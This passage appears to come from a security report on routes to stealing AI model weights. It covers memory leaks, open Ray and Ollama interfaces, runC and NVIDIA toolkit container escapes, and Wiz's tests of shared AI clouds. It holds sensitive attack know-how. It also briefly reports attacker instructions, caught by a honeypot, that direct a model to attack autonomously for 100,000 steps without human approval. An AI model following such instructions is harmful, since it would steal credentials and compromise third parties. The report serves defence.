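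According to MongoDB (2025), its own engineers detected the flaw on 12 December, finished fixing the company's hosted service on 18 December and published the flaw the next day. Customers who ran their own databases had to install the fix themselves. MongoDB posted a notice on its community forum on 23 December, and working attack code became public three days later. Many administrators therefore had about a week after the flaw was published, over Christmas, to install the fix before the attack code was available. On 29 December, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, according to the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

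CyberScoop's *MongoBleed defect swirls, stamping out hope of year-end respite* (2025) reports that a scan on 29 December found nearly 79,000 MongoDB servers open to the internet, of which almost 75,000 may not have been patched against MongoBleed. Wiz's *MongoBleed (CVE-2025-14847) exploited in the wild* reports that 42 per cent of cloud environments have a vulnerable version, but that figure includes databases that outsiders cannot reach.

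It is much less clear what the attackers got. Ben Read of the security company Wiz told CyberScoop that such a leak leaves no malware on the disk and no lasting evidence that anyone took data. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, another security company, called details of real attacks "oddly lacking" and doubted that getting anything useful was as easy as people assumed. Rapid7's *MongoBleed CVE-2025-14847* (2025) explains that attackers can't choose which memory comes back, so they have to repeat the request and hope it returns something useful. Rapid7 tested a tool that automates this and collects 10 MB at a time. The company advised administrators to replace every credential that the server's memory might have contained. Security companies and governments agree that attackers used the flaw, but neither Wiz nor Rapid7 names a victim or a system that someone broke into with a leaked secret.

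### The signing key that Storm-0558 stole

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. It took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. These figures come from the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which also reports that several sources judged the group to have ties to the Chinese government.

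The group Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens, which show a server that a user has logged in. With the key, the group could make its own tokens. These should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, also accepted them for organisations' accounts. The group could therefore open essentially any mailbox in the service.

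Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) offered an explanation of the theft. The signing system had crashed in April 2021 and written a crash dump. Microsoft's software normally removes secrets from dumps, but a timing error had left the key in this one. Staff then moved the dump from an isolated production network to a debugging environment on the company's internet-connected corporate network, where an automatic scan for credentials missed the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft had not kept its logs long enough to have a record of the theft itself, but it called this the "most probable" route.

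On 12 March 2024 Microsoft added a correction above the original text, saying it had not found any crash dump containing the key. The timing error had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key could be in it. Microsoft had also described moving such dumps as consistent with its standard debugging process. The correction explained that Microsoft's rules had not forbidden this, so it could have happened.

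The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined major incidents, concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key and had no evidence that the key was ever in a dump. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft was still investigating 46 hypotheses about the theft, including a quantum computer that could break the encryption and an insider who stole the key during its creation. Soon after publishing the crash-dump theory, Microsoft had judged it no more probable than the others, but it left the text uncorrected for six months. It told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because a company that does not know how an intruder got in cannot know whether it has closed the gap, and customers who believed the published account could not judge their own risk. Many retellings still repeat the 2023 account without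 the correction.

Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that mistakes by its staff let key material out of the secure signing environment, and that Storm-0558 used an engineer's account to reach it in a debugging environment. There is little evidence for this. The group did break into Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account between April and August 2021. Microsoft says the group had compromised the engineer's device before Microsoft bought the engineer's employer. But Microsoft connects that break-in with the stolen key mainly because it knows of no other intrusion by the group, and the Board reports no direct evidence of a link.

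Microsoft's rule change is more useful evidence. Its standard debugging process now prohibits staff from taking such material out of the production environment, so Microsoft previously had no rule to stop crash dumps from leaving the isolated network that held its signing system. Staff have a reason to move dumps, because the engineers who read them often work on a more open network than the server does. Operators of model servers have the same reason, and some GPU core dumps contain the weights.

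### Cariad's heap dump

The best-documented example of how data can be stolen from memory comes from Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary. Cariad ran a Java program with a diagnostic function that sends a heap dump, a copy of the program's working memory, over the web. Cariad had left the function switched on, and *Personal Data of 800,000 VW Group EV Owners Was Left Publicly Accessible* (Braga, 2024) reports that downloading the dump required no password.

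The dump contained working keys to Cariad's storage at Amazon in plain text, according to Wiz (2024). It also contained secrets for the Volkswagen Group's login service, according to Steevens, a journalist at the German computer magazine *iX*. *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is"), a talk by Flüpke and Kreil at a hackers' congress in December 2024, reported that these secrets gave access to 9.5 terabytes of status reports, which included the locations of 807,357 cars. The coordinates were precise to about 10 centimetres for 468,721 of them. The secrets also gave access to more than 600,000 user records with names, email addresses and, in some cases, home addresses. With this data, the speakers could show where people lived, worked and took their children to school.

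An anonymous whistleblower discovered the data, according to heise online's *Stored in the cloud*. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, informed Cariad on 26 November 2024, and Cariad closed the gap within hours. But it overlooked one of the exposed passwords, an oversight that Flüpke and Kreil list among the company's mistakes.

Volkswagen admitted the error but disputed how easy the access had been. CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* quotes the company describing a "very complex, multi-stage process". That is hard to reconcile with the talk, in which the speakers searched the dump for readable text and exchanged the secrets they found for an access token. Volkswagen also said that nobody except the club had seen the data, but Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks* points out that someone else could have found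 the same opening unnoticed.

### From small secrets to model weights

The data leaked in these cases was small. One of the primes in the Heartbleed challenge takes up 128 bytes, and a 30 GB model is more than 200 million times as large.

Size alone protects a model less than that ratio suggests. At 64 KB per reply, 30 GB would fill about 460,000 replies, and Indutny sent 2.5 million requests in a day. Suppose that each reply contained one of those 460,000 blocks, picked at random. The share of the model that he could expect to collect would be

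1 − e^(−2,500,000 ÷ 460,000) ≈ 0.996,

or nearly all of it. With a model of 600 GB, the same number of requests would yield about 24 per cent.

The stronger protection is that a Heartbleed reply contains only the memory just above the incoming message, rather than a random sample. A server uses the same area for one message after another, so millions of replies return mostly the changing contents of one small region. A thief can keep collecting passwords this way because new ones keep passing through. But the weights stay where the engine put them, so a thief who misses them with the first thousand requests will probably miss them with the next million.

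MongoBleed leaked memory that the program had already freed, so a similar bug in a serving engine would not expose weights still in use. The engine also frees its host copy of the weights after moving them to the GPU, but memory allocators usually return blocks that large to the operating system, which wipes them before another program can use them.

Heartbleed, MongoBleed and Cariad's dump exposed only host memory, so leaks like them would not expose weights in GPU memory. But a server that runs a small model on its CPU keeps the weights in host memory, where such a leak could expose them. Ollama can run models this way and has had a memory flaw of its own.

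A thief who gets most of a key can sometimes calculate the rest, as happened with the damaged prime in the Heartbleed case, but no comparable formula gives a model's missing weights. Even a thief who had every block of weights would have to put the blocks in order, although the regular layout of weights in memory would help.

Another difference is that the owner can revoke a stolen key but has no equivalent remedy for stolen weights. Microsoft invalidated the 2016 key on 24 June 2023, and Storm-0558 went back almost immediately to phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords). Cloudflare's *The Heartbleed Aftermath* describes how the company replaced all the certificates it managed after Heartbleed. A thief's copy of the weights keeps working even if the owner trains a better model.

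Owners often fail to replace keys that may have leaked. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 10 per cent of the sites still vulnerable to Heartbleed two days after its disclosure replaced their certificates within the next month. Of those that did, 14 per cent kept the same private key, which made the replacement pointless. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing keys of this kind that year after the manual process caused a large outage. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the stolen key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys manually or had automated the process.

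Most of these differences stop mattering if the thief wants a credential instead of the weights. Cariad's dump gave access to 9.5 TB of data, about the size of 15 copies of a 600 GB model, because it contained the keys to the storage holding that data. A leaked credential for a checkpoint store would expose model weights in the same way. It could come from the inference engine, but also from a monitoring tool or an internal website whose credential can read that store.

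Cariad's credentials were still valid, worked from outside the company's network and gave access to the car data. The key policy that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend for weights would stop a thief who had only a storage password, but it would have to cover every copy. Flüpke and Kreil suspected that some of the data they saw was a backup from a larger collection. A developer's backups of a model may likewise have weaker protection than the checkpoint in daily use.

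### Leaks that stay hidden

Leaks become known only when someone discovers and discloses them, and chance played a large part in these cases. The State Department noticed Storm-0558 because it had paid Microsoft for a premium licence with extra logs and had written its own alarm rule for them. Few other victims, if any, had those logs. The Cariad leak came to light through a whistleblower. Flüpke and Kreil complain that people who test other companies' security can face up to two years in prison under German law, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about what they find. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, cloud companies do not always publish flaws that they can fix without their customers' help.

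For these reasons, memory contents have probably leaked much more often than the public record suggests. The well-known cases are also unusually severe, because few people write about a crash dump that sat on an open server but contained nothing of value. This makes it impossible to estimate from the public record how likely a given leak is to lead to a serious theft.

Stolen weights would be harder to notice than a stolen key. Storm-0558 had to use its stolen key on Microsoft's servers, which left log entries that exposed the intrusion, possibly two years after the theft. A thief who copies a model can run it on private machines, where the model's owner has no logs to check. So the lack of a reported theft is only weak evidence that a model's weights are safe.

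## Debugging and administration interfaces left open: incidents and internet scans

Outsiders obtained Cariad's heap dump through a diagnostic function that needed no password. Much of the software around a model server has similar functions, and operators have left some far more powerful ones open to the internet.

An administration interface can usually do anything the program behind it can, because operators need it to. Ray, the framework vLLM can use to spread a model over several machines, has a Jobs API that runs callers' commands on the cluster. Ray's developers, like vLLM's, rely on the operator to keep outsiders away with firewalls and separate networks. A password seems unnecessary on such a network, and many projects ship without one.

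Security then depends entirely on the network settings, which are easy to get wrong. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, accepts connections only from the same machine by default. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* explains that changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, and Ollama does not require a login. Ray users can make a similar mistake just by using a published template. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reports that many templates for installing Ray in a cloud make its control panel listen on every network the machine is connected to.

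Operators may not know that an interface exists. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers with NVIDIA's GPU monitoring tool, DCGM Exporter, open to the internet. About a quarter also exposed the tool's profiling functions. Lava's researchers first blamed the operators, but then found the same functions open when they ran NVIDIA's official container unchanged. Attackers could use these functions to crash the tool and slow down the server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government agency's list of flaws, adds information disclosure as a possible effect. However, the tool runs separately from the inference engine and collects figures such as temperature and memory use, so it should not need to hold weights. NVIDIA has since turned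 the profiling functions off by default.

### Tesla's Kubernetes console

In February 2018, the security company RedLock reported that intruders had broken into Tesla's Amazon Web Services account. *Tesla Cloud Account Data Breach Revealed in RedLock Security Report* (Rash, 2018) traces the break-in to a Kubernetes administration console that had no password. In the console, the intruders found credentials for the Amazon account, which gave them access to a storage bucket containing telemetry from Tesla's cars.

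Almost the same route led to Cariad's data six years later. But the only thing the intruders at Tesla are known to have taken is computing power, which they used to mine cryptocurrency. To avoid attention, they stayed off public mining pools, hid their traffic behind Cloudflare's network and apparently kept processor use low.

Tesla said it fixed the problem within hours of hearing about it. According to Naked Security's *Tesla cryptojacked by currency miners*, the company believed only test cars used by its engineers were affected. Neither Naked Security nor Rash reports how long the console was open or that anyone copied the telemetry, and neither mentions AI models among the exposed data. RedLock found hundreds of other consoles without passwords, including some at the insurer Aviva and the SIM-card maker Gemalto.

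### ShadowRay

The attacks on Ray are more relevant to weights because companies use Ray to train and serve models. In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers had used the Jobs API to take over hundreds of Ray clusters, each made up of many machines. It named the attacks ShadowRay. Most of the clusters it identified already contained cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells, connections that let an outsider run commands on a machine.

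Oligo says the attackers had controlled some machines for at least seven months, but its evidence for that figure is fairly thin. It counts from 5 September 2023, when a server that the attackers used began accepting connections. The first miner that Oligo noticed on a victim's machine dates from 21 February 2024, about a month before the report.

Many of the clusters ran as root, and Oligo Security found that attackers could reach working credentials for production databases, cloud accounts, the messaging service Slack and the payment company Stripe. Ray's job history recorded attackers repeatedly reading the file where Linux stores password hashes (scrambled forms of users' passwords). Some machines held tokens for private repositories on Hugging Face, a site where companies store and share models. Such a token may be enough to download a private checkpoint.

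Oligo wrote that an attacker "could" steal models or tamper with them, but it did not identify any stolen or altered model. Techzine's *Large-scale attack on Ray framework exposes AI security risks*, however, states as fact that the attacks led to manipulated models.

Oligo's researchers discovered a second campaign in early November 2025. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, attribute it to new attackers, who may have been active since September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to run their software on every machine in a cluster. They limited it to about 60 per cent of the processors, disguised it as part of the operating system and hid its GPU use from Ray's monitoring. They also shut down rival groups' miners on the same machines. When the code-hosting site GitLab removed their account, they moved to GitHub within days, and when GitHub removed them too, they were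 back within two hours.

This time the exposed data included weights. On some machines, Lumelsky and Elbaz found weight files for private models the victims had built. Another server had access to a shared drive with a 240 GB archive of one company's source code, models and datasets. Copying 240 GB takes about half an hour at one gigabit per second, and the attackers kept a reverse shell open on one cluster for 22 hours. The models were on disk, so the attackers would not have needed to read GPU memory to copy them.

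Even so, Lumelsky and Elbaz say only that the attackers could have stolen weights. They report that attackers took database credentials and computing power, and that those in the first campaign also took unspecified data from running AI workloads. Their evidence might well miss a stolen model, since much of it comes from Ray's job history, which shows an attacker opening a reverse shell but generally not what the attacker types into it afterwards.

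### Flaw or design choice

Researchers at several organisations, including the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI, reported five flaws in Ray to its maintainer, Anyscale, in late 2023. Anyscale fixed four but replied that the fifth, the missing login on the Jobs API, was not a flaw. It argued that the API is meant to run callers' code and that, according to the documentation, Ray should be used only on a strictly controlled network. Anyscale agreed that Ray should eventually have a login, but said that adding one was complicated and might break existing programs.

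The public register of software flaws lists the problem as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and the label "disputed", which means that the register's operators take no side. Oligo Security points out that many scanning tools skip disputed entries, and in early 2024 Google's database of open-source flaws did not list this one, so security teams that relied on these tools got no warning. By November 2025 Google's database included it, and Anyscale offered a program that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet. But Lumelsky and Elbaz write that users still could not fix the problem by installing a particular version.

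Anyscale is right that the attackers used the API as its developers designed it, but a great many operators have clearly either not read the warning in the documentation or ignored it. Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 200,000 Ray servers open to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first report. The count is rough because it includes decoys set up by researchers, and a caption in the same article gives the growth as tenfold, which doesn't fit a starting point of a few thousand.

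Who is right makes little difference to the safety of the weights, because anyone who can submit a job gets the permissions of the Ray process. If the cluster is running vLLM, the weights are on the same machines.

### What the scans count

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys searched for open Ollama servers for 293 days and found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. Far fewer were open at any one time. More than a third of the hosts appeared only once, while about 23,000 (13 per cent) accounted for three-quarters of all sightings. If the scan identified hosts by IP address, it may also have counted some computers several times, because home internet connections sometimes change address. Over half of the hosts were on fixed-line telecoms networks, which include home connections.

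Few of these machines hold weights worth stealing. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, which Meta, Alibaba and Google publish for anyone to download. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, and most of the models were compressed to 4 bits per weight, or roughly 4 to 7 GB per file. The exceptions are models that their owners have trained further on private data. SentinelLABS sorted models by family, so its counts presumably don't distinguish a company's private version of Llama from the public one.

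Intruder, a company that sells security scans, published an account of its May 2026 scan in The Hacker News. It started from certificate transparency logs, public lists of the certificates that websites use for encryption, and found about 2 million hosts with 1 million exposed services. It then sent the word "Hello" to every Ollama server that listed a connected model. Of more than 5,200 servers, about 1,600 (31 per cent) answered without asking for a login. That is far below the SentinelLABS figure, probably because Intruder's method finds only machines linked to a certificate, and because one scan catches fewer short-lived servers than 293 days of scanning.

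Intruder also identified 518 models that were proxies for well-known ones from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the underlying model is closed, its weights are not on the exposed server, and the most valuable thing there is likely to be the API key through which the queries are billed.

The same applies to much of the other exposed AI software. Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that Censys found 164,088 internet addresses running any of 44 AI-related products in October 2025, and 267,915 in July 2026. But more than two-fifths of the July total were servers running n8n, a tool that connects AI agents to other services. These servers store credentials for those services but don't need to hold a model. Voice&Data's *AI infrastructure opens new gateways to cloud compromise* reports that the security company TrendAI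 counted more than 23,000 exposed copies of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models elsewhere.

Lava's scans found hardware closer to the kind that runs valuable models, and they show that not all careless operators are hobbyists. The open monitoring tools reported more than 12,000 GPUs at nearly 300 organisations, including H100s and the newer B300s. Some of the servers belonged to customers of specialist GPU clouds such as Lambda and Voltage Park.

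Lava also looked for exposed baseboard management controllers, small processors that let an administrator restart a server or reinstall its operating system remotely. Mitchell (2026), in *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*, reports that nearly 25,000 of the controllers gave out data derived from their passwords without requiring a login, which could help an attacker recover the passwords. An attacker who took over a controller could start the server with different software and read any unencrypted weight files on its disks, although restarting would normally erase the copy of the weights in GPU memory. The count covers all kinds of servers, and it is unclear how many run models.

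### What the attackers want

Scans show which servers are open but not what an attacker would do with them, so researchers also use honeypots, decoy servers that record what their visitors do. In 2026 the security company Symantec ran one that looked like an unprotected AI service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that the honeypot received more than 127,000 requests between when it was set up and when Symantec published its findings on 21 October. Most were searches for usable models, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for configuration files, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*.

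Some of the requests came from an attack tool that needed a model to direct it. Its operators sent the decoy their full instructions, which told the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, finding new targets, stealing databases and credentials, and installing cryptocurrency miners. The number of attackers is hard to estimate from the 127,000 requests, since one program can send thousands. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode'* notes that Symantec did not give the number of attackers or victims.

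Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes another decoy, a cheap Raspberry Pi computer set up to look like a powerful AI server. The scanning service Shodan found it within three hours, and the decoy received more than 113,000 requests in the following month. Almost all the attacks were attempts to use the model for free. The researcher saw no attempts to run code on the machine or gain root access, though Kaspersky's editors suspect that some may not have been logged.

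These results are weak evidence about weight theft. The Raspberry Pi appeared to be running a variant of Qwen3, which anyone can download, so visitors had no reason to steal it. A decoy that appeared to hold a secret model would be a better test.

The evidence on motive is much more consistent. At the time of the Tesla case, RedLock's technology chief, Gaurav Kumar, told Rash that cryptocurrencies had made stealing computing power far more lucrative than stealing data. Using other people's models has since become a second way to profit from stolen computing power. IT Brew reports that Didier Stevens of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told readers that scanners look for open models "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them". *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes someone developing an automated hacking tool who ran it on a stranger's open Ollama server instead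 of paying for a commercial model.

Attackers can also sell stolen access. In *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, Shivam describes a May 2026 case in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests through a company's cloud account in two minutes. Many of the requests seemed to come from the attacker's own customers. Stolen weights are harder to make money from, because the thief has to find a buyer or pay for GPUs to run the model.

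That explains why ordinary criminals leave weights alone, but it would not deter a rival company or a government that wanted one particular model. The attackers who ran cryptocurrency miners on Ray clusters already had enough access to copy the models they found there. A spy could have used the same opening and would have had no reason to run a miner, which might reveal the intrusion.

The scans also reveal little about the leading AI laboratories. They find only what is open to the internet, so they mostly measure how many operators have made that mistake, and none of the counts above lists a leading laboratory among the owners. But laboratories use some of the same software. OpenAI, for example, runs Ray in production, according to Anyscale. A Jobs API behind a firewall is just as powerful as an exposed one and may also lack a login. Outside scans cannot count such interfaces, but an intruder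 who has taken over an employee's laptop may be able to reach them.

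## Container escapes and tests of shared AI clouds

When an intruder gets past the firewall and runs a command on a model server, the command usually runs inside a container. So does a model that a customer uploads to a shared AI cloud. What the intruder or customer can read depends largely on how well the container isolates their program from the rest of the machine.

### What isolates a container

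A container is a group of ordinary processes that the host's Linux kernel gives a restricted view of the machine. Namespaces give the group its own list of processes, its own files and its own network connections, so a program inside normally can't see anything that belongs to another container. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time the group can use. Linux also divides the powers of root into separate privileges and gives a container only some of them, so root inside a container is much weaker than root on the host.

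A program called a container runtime sets all this up from a container image, a package of files that includes the program to run. Engineers build this image before the program runs, so it is unrelated to the memory images that snapshots produce.

Because containers share the host's kernel, one kernel bug can defeat all of these limits at once. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that 5,976 Linux kernel flaws had been published in 2026 by October. Most probably can't be used to escape a typical container, because many kernel flaws affect functions that a given server never uses and some require special privileges. One flaw in the article, for example, works only for programs with network administration rights.

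Working attacks are better evidence. Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota* describes a flaw caused by one misplaced exclamation mark in the kernel's packet-filtering code. Developers fixed it in February 2026, and in June Exodus Intelligence published a complete attack that lets an unprivileged user gain root access and escape a container. According to iThome's *容器逃逸*, CISA also warned in June 2026 that attackers were exploiting a kernel flaw from 2022 that allows container escapes.

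### Why a GPU container needs more from the host

A container cannot use a GPU until a program on the host gives it access to the device and to driver libraries that match the host's driver. On most servers with NVIDIA hardware, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit does this. Docker, a common program for running containers, passes the new container's definition to the toolkit. The toolkit adds a hook, which is an instruction to run a helper program partway through the set-up. The runtime builds the container and calls the hook, and the helper adds the GPU devices and libraries to the container. The runtime then applies the remaining restrictions and starts the customer's program.

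Wiz considered that order of events dangerous because the helper handles files from the container image before some of the container's restrictions take effect. The helper runs on the host with high privileges, and an attacker may have written those files. A container without a GPU skips this step.

The exposure continues once the container is running, because its programs send commands to the GPU driver in the host's kernel. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports 14 flaws in a driver update of May 2026, the worst rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 98 driver flaws in NVIDIA's bulletin of 30 September, 63 of them rated high. Some allow programs to read or write memory outside the permitted area. The bulletin covers Windows as well as Linux, so only some of the flaws apply to model servers.

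### Flaws in runC

runC, the default runtime for Docker and Kubernetes, has had several escapes. In 2019, researchers found that a program inside a container could overwrite the host's runC program, which would later run as root. Working attack code was public within days. In January 2024, the security company Snyk disclosed a group of flaws called "Leaky Vessels". In one of them, runC left a host directory open while starting a container, and a malicious image could use it to reach the host's files. Snyk knew of no attacks at the time.

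Three more flaws followed in November 2025, each with a severity of 7.3. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that runC protected certain kernel settings files from the container, but did not check whether the container had swapped one file for a link to another. An attacker could use such a swap to write to the protected files and take control of the host. The attack required starting a container with unusual settings or from a malicious image. runC's developers fixed the flaws in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. No attacker had used the flaws when Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* reported the fixes.

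Operators can limit the damage from such mistakes. CNCF recommends user namespaces, which map root inside the container to an unprivileged account on the host, and advises against running programs as root there at all. But the basic problem is hard to remove, because a runtime has to do privileged work on files that the container's author controls. NVIDIA's toolkit also does this kind of work and has had a similar flaw.

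### Flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

Wiz reported the first serious vulnerability in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024. Its researchers were originally investigating whether customers sharing a GPU could read each other's models through it. They set that question aside when they saw how many ways the toolkit might be attacked.

This is a "time of check to time of use" flaw. The toolkit checked a list of file locations inside the container and then attached the files one by one. Attaching one file could change where the next location pointed, so a location that had passed the check could then lead outside the container. An attacker who controlled the container image could use this to make the host's entire file system appear inside the container.

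At first the attacker could only read those files. That may already be enough to steal a model, since the weight files are often on the host's disk. The attacker could also send commands to Docker to start a new container with full privileges, which amounts to root access on the host. Wiz says the attacker could then debug running processes, which on a model server would include the inference engine.

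NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September 2024, but it was incomplete and could be bypassed. NVIDIA fixed the bypass, CVE-2025-23359, in version 1.17.4.

The researchers presented another flaw, CVE-2025-23266, at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that one of the toolkit's privileged helpers inherited settings from the container image. An attacker could use one of these settings to make the helper load a malicious library from the image and run its code as root on the host. The attack needed no precise timing, and its build file was three lines long.

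| Flaw | Published | Severity | Class of error | Toolkit version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | A location changes after the toolkit checks it | 1.16.2, incomplete |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 8.3 | A way around the first fix | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | A privileged helper accepts settings from the image | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | Something changes between the check and the use | 1.19.1 |

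The fourth flaw came almost two years after the first and is in the same class. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, the flaw may let an attacker run code and gain privileges. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* listed no reports of attacks as of mid-November 2026.

Choosing a different set-up method would not have avoided all of these flaws. The Container Device Interface, a newer way to connect a GPU, bypassed the code with the 2024 flaw. But in toolkit versions before 1.17.5, CVE-2025-23266 affected only that method.

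Wiz estimates that CVE-2025-23266 affects 37 per cent of cloud environments, according to The Hacker News. An environment is presumably one organisation's set of cloud accounts, counted as affected if any machine in it has a vulnerable version of the toolkit. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of GPU servers that an attacker could take over, or the share of organisations that run strangers' container images. Many ready-made machine images include the toolkit, and Wiz advises administrators to find out where it is actually in use before deciding what to patch first.

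The attack arrives inside a container image, so it works whether or not the server is open to the internet. The internet scans described earlier would therefore miss a vulnerable server. A company that runs only images it built itself is fairly safe unless someone tampers with one, but a cloud that runs customers' images routinely accepts files from possible attackers.

### Tests on Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP

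In 2024 Wiz published tests of three shared AI clouds. Its researchers signed up as customers, uploaded their own models or training jobs, and told the companies what they had been able to access.

At Hugging Face, the researchers put their code in a model file saved as pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels dangerous ones, but it still ran them. The code started in a pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together. From there it could request the host machine's credentials from Amazon's metadata service. The researchers used these credentials to list every pod in the cluster and read some of the cluster's secrets.

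Wiz concluded that it could have reached other customers' private models. A later summary in Wiz's threat database says that it did. The detailed account describes secrets and a list of pods but does not mention anyone copying another customer's weights. In a separate Hugging Face service for hosting applications, the researchers could read and overwrite other customers' container images in a shared registry, the store from which servers fetch images.

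Hugging Face confirmed that its sandbox had shortcomings and said it had resolved them. It also tightened the separation between the areas where models run and started using Wiz's products to look for flaws. It still allows pickle files because many users depend on them, but it promotes Safetensors, a safer format that stores weights without code.

The researchers got less far at Replicate. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* reports that the researchers' container had too few privileges for an easy escape to the host. But it shared a network namespace with a trusted Replicate container, which had an unencrypted connection to a queue holding many customers' requests. The researchers could read and alter prompts and answers by inserting commands into that connection. They tested this on a request from a second account of their own.

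An attacker could have sent queries to other customers' private models in this way but could not have copied the weights. Replicate had known that its internal traffic needed encryption but thought its container isolation gave it more time, according to *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024). On 2 February 2024 Replicate removed the network privileges the attack required, and by 20 February it was encrypting all internal traffic from the models' pods. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

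Wiz's researchers gained the most access at SAP AI Core, a service for training and running business models. SAP let them run their own code by design but blocked most network connections. *SAPwned* describes how they removed that block using two settings that SAP had failed to forbid. They then found six file stores that needed no password and contained customers' code and training data. They also found an old administration service without a login, which let them start a pod with full control of the cluster.

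Someone with that control could have opened other customers' pods and taken their models. The researchers tested credential theft on their own account and retrieved its keys for Amazon, Docker and an SAP database in plain text. SAP fixed the first flaw in February 2024, but the researchers bypassed the fix within two weeks, and SAP finished the repairs in May.

These three tests involved very little container escape in the strict sense. The researchers did not need a kernel flaw at Hugging Face or SAP, because credentials and internal services gave them more access than a single host would have. *Kubernetes attack surface explodes* (van Klinken, 2026) describes a real attack that also relied on credentials rather than a kernel flaw. In mid-2025, a North Korean group tricked a developer at a cryptocurrency exchange and used the developer's cloud session to start a malicious pod. The pod obtained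 an administrator's token, which the group used to move through the cluster and steal millions in cryptocurrency.

### What an escape added

The researchers later tested CVE-2024-0132 on live services, and *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) presents the results from two of them. At Replicate, they escaped to the host and found the password for the same central queue that Wiz had reached earlier. Encrypting the network traffic did not prevent this because root access to the host let them read the password where a program stored it. They could again reach prompts and answers.

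At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, the host's files included credentials for the Kubernetes cluster, which let the researchers list more than 700 machines and read customers' secrets. Ben-Sasson and Riancho say they could access customers' source code and models. The models were probably accessible through storage and container images, because the presentation doesn't mention reading GPU memory. Both companies worked with the researchers to fix the problems.

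Wiz, the security company that did all of these tests, sells products that look for such weaknesses. Hugging Face's and Replicate's own accounts support its main findings about their services, so there is little doubt that the flaws existed. It is much less clear how common they were, because Wiz says it reviewed several leading services but describes only those where it found something. The three original tests are good evidence that young AI clouds had weak separation between customers in 2024, but they are more than two years old and so are weak evidence about the same clouds today.

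### Stronger ways to separate customers

Wiz advises cloud operators to assume that containers will fail and to add at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. These barriers differ mainly in what two customers still share.

| Arrangement | What neighbours still share | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Containers on one host | The host's kernel, GPU driver and container runtime | The runC and NVIDIA toolkit flaws |
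| Containers with a small kernel of their own, such as gVisor | The GPU driver, the set-up tools and a small part of the host's kernel | CVE-2024-0132 |
| Virtual machines | The hypervisor and the host code that handles their network and disks | PwnEscape |
| Dedicated hosts | The network, storage and cluster administration | The cluster credentials at Paperspace |

Google's gVisor intercepts a container's calls to the kernel and handles most of them itself, which leaves an attacker far fewer kernel bugs to exploit. GPU commands are an exception because gVisor passes them to the host's driver. Container set-up is another weak point, and Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 could bring host files into a gVisor container, although the step from there to root needed changes on some Linux systems.

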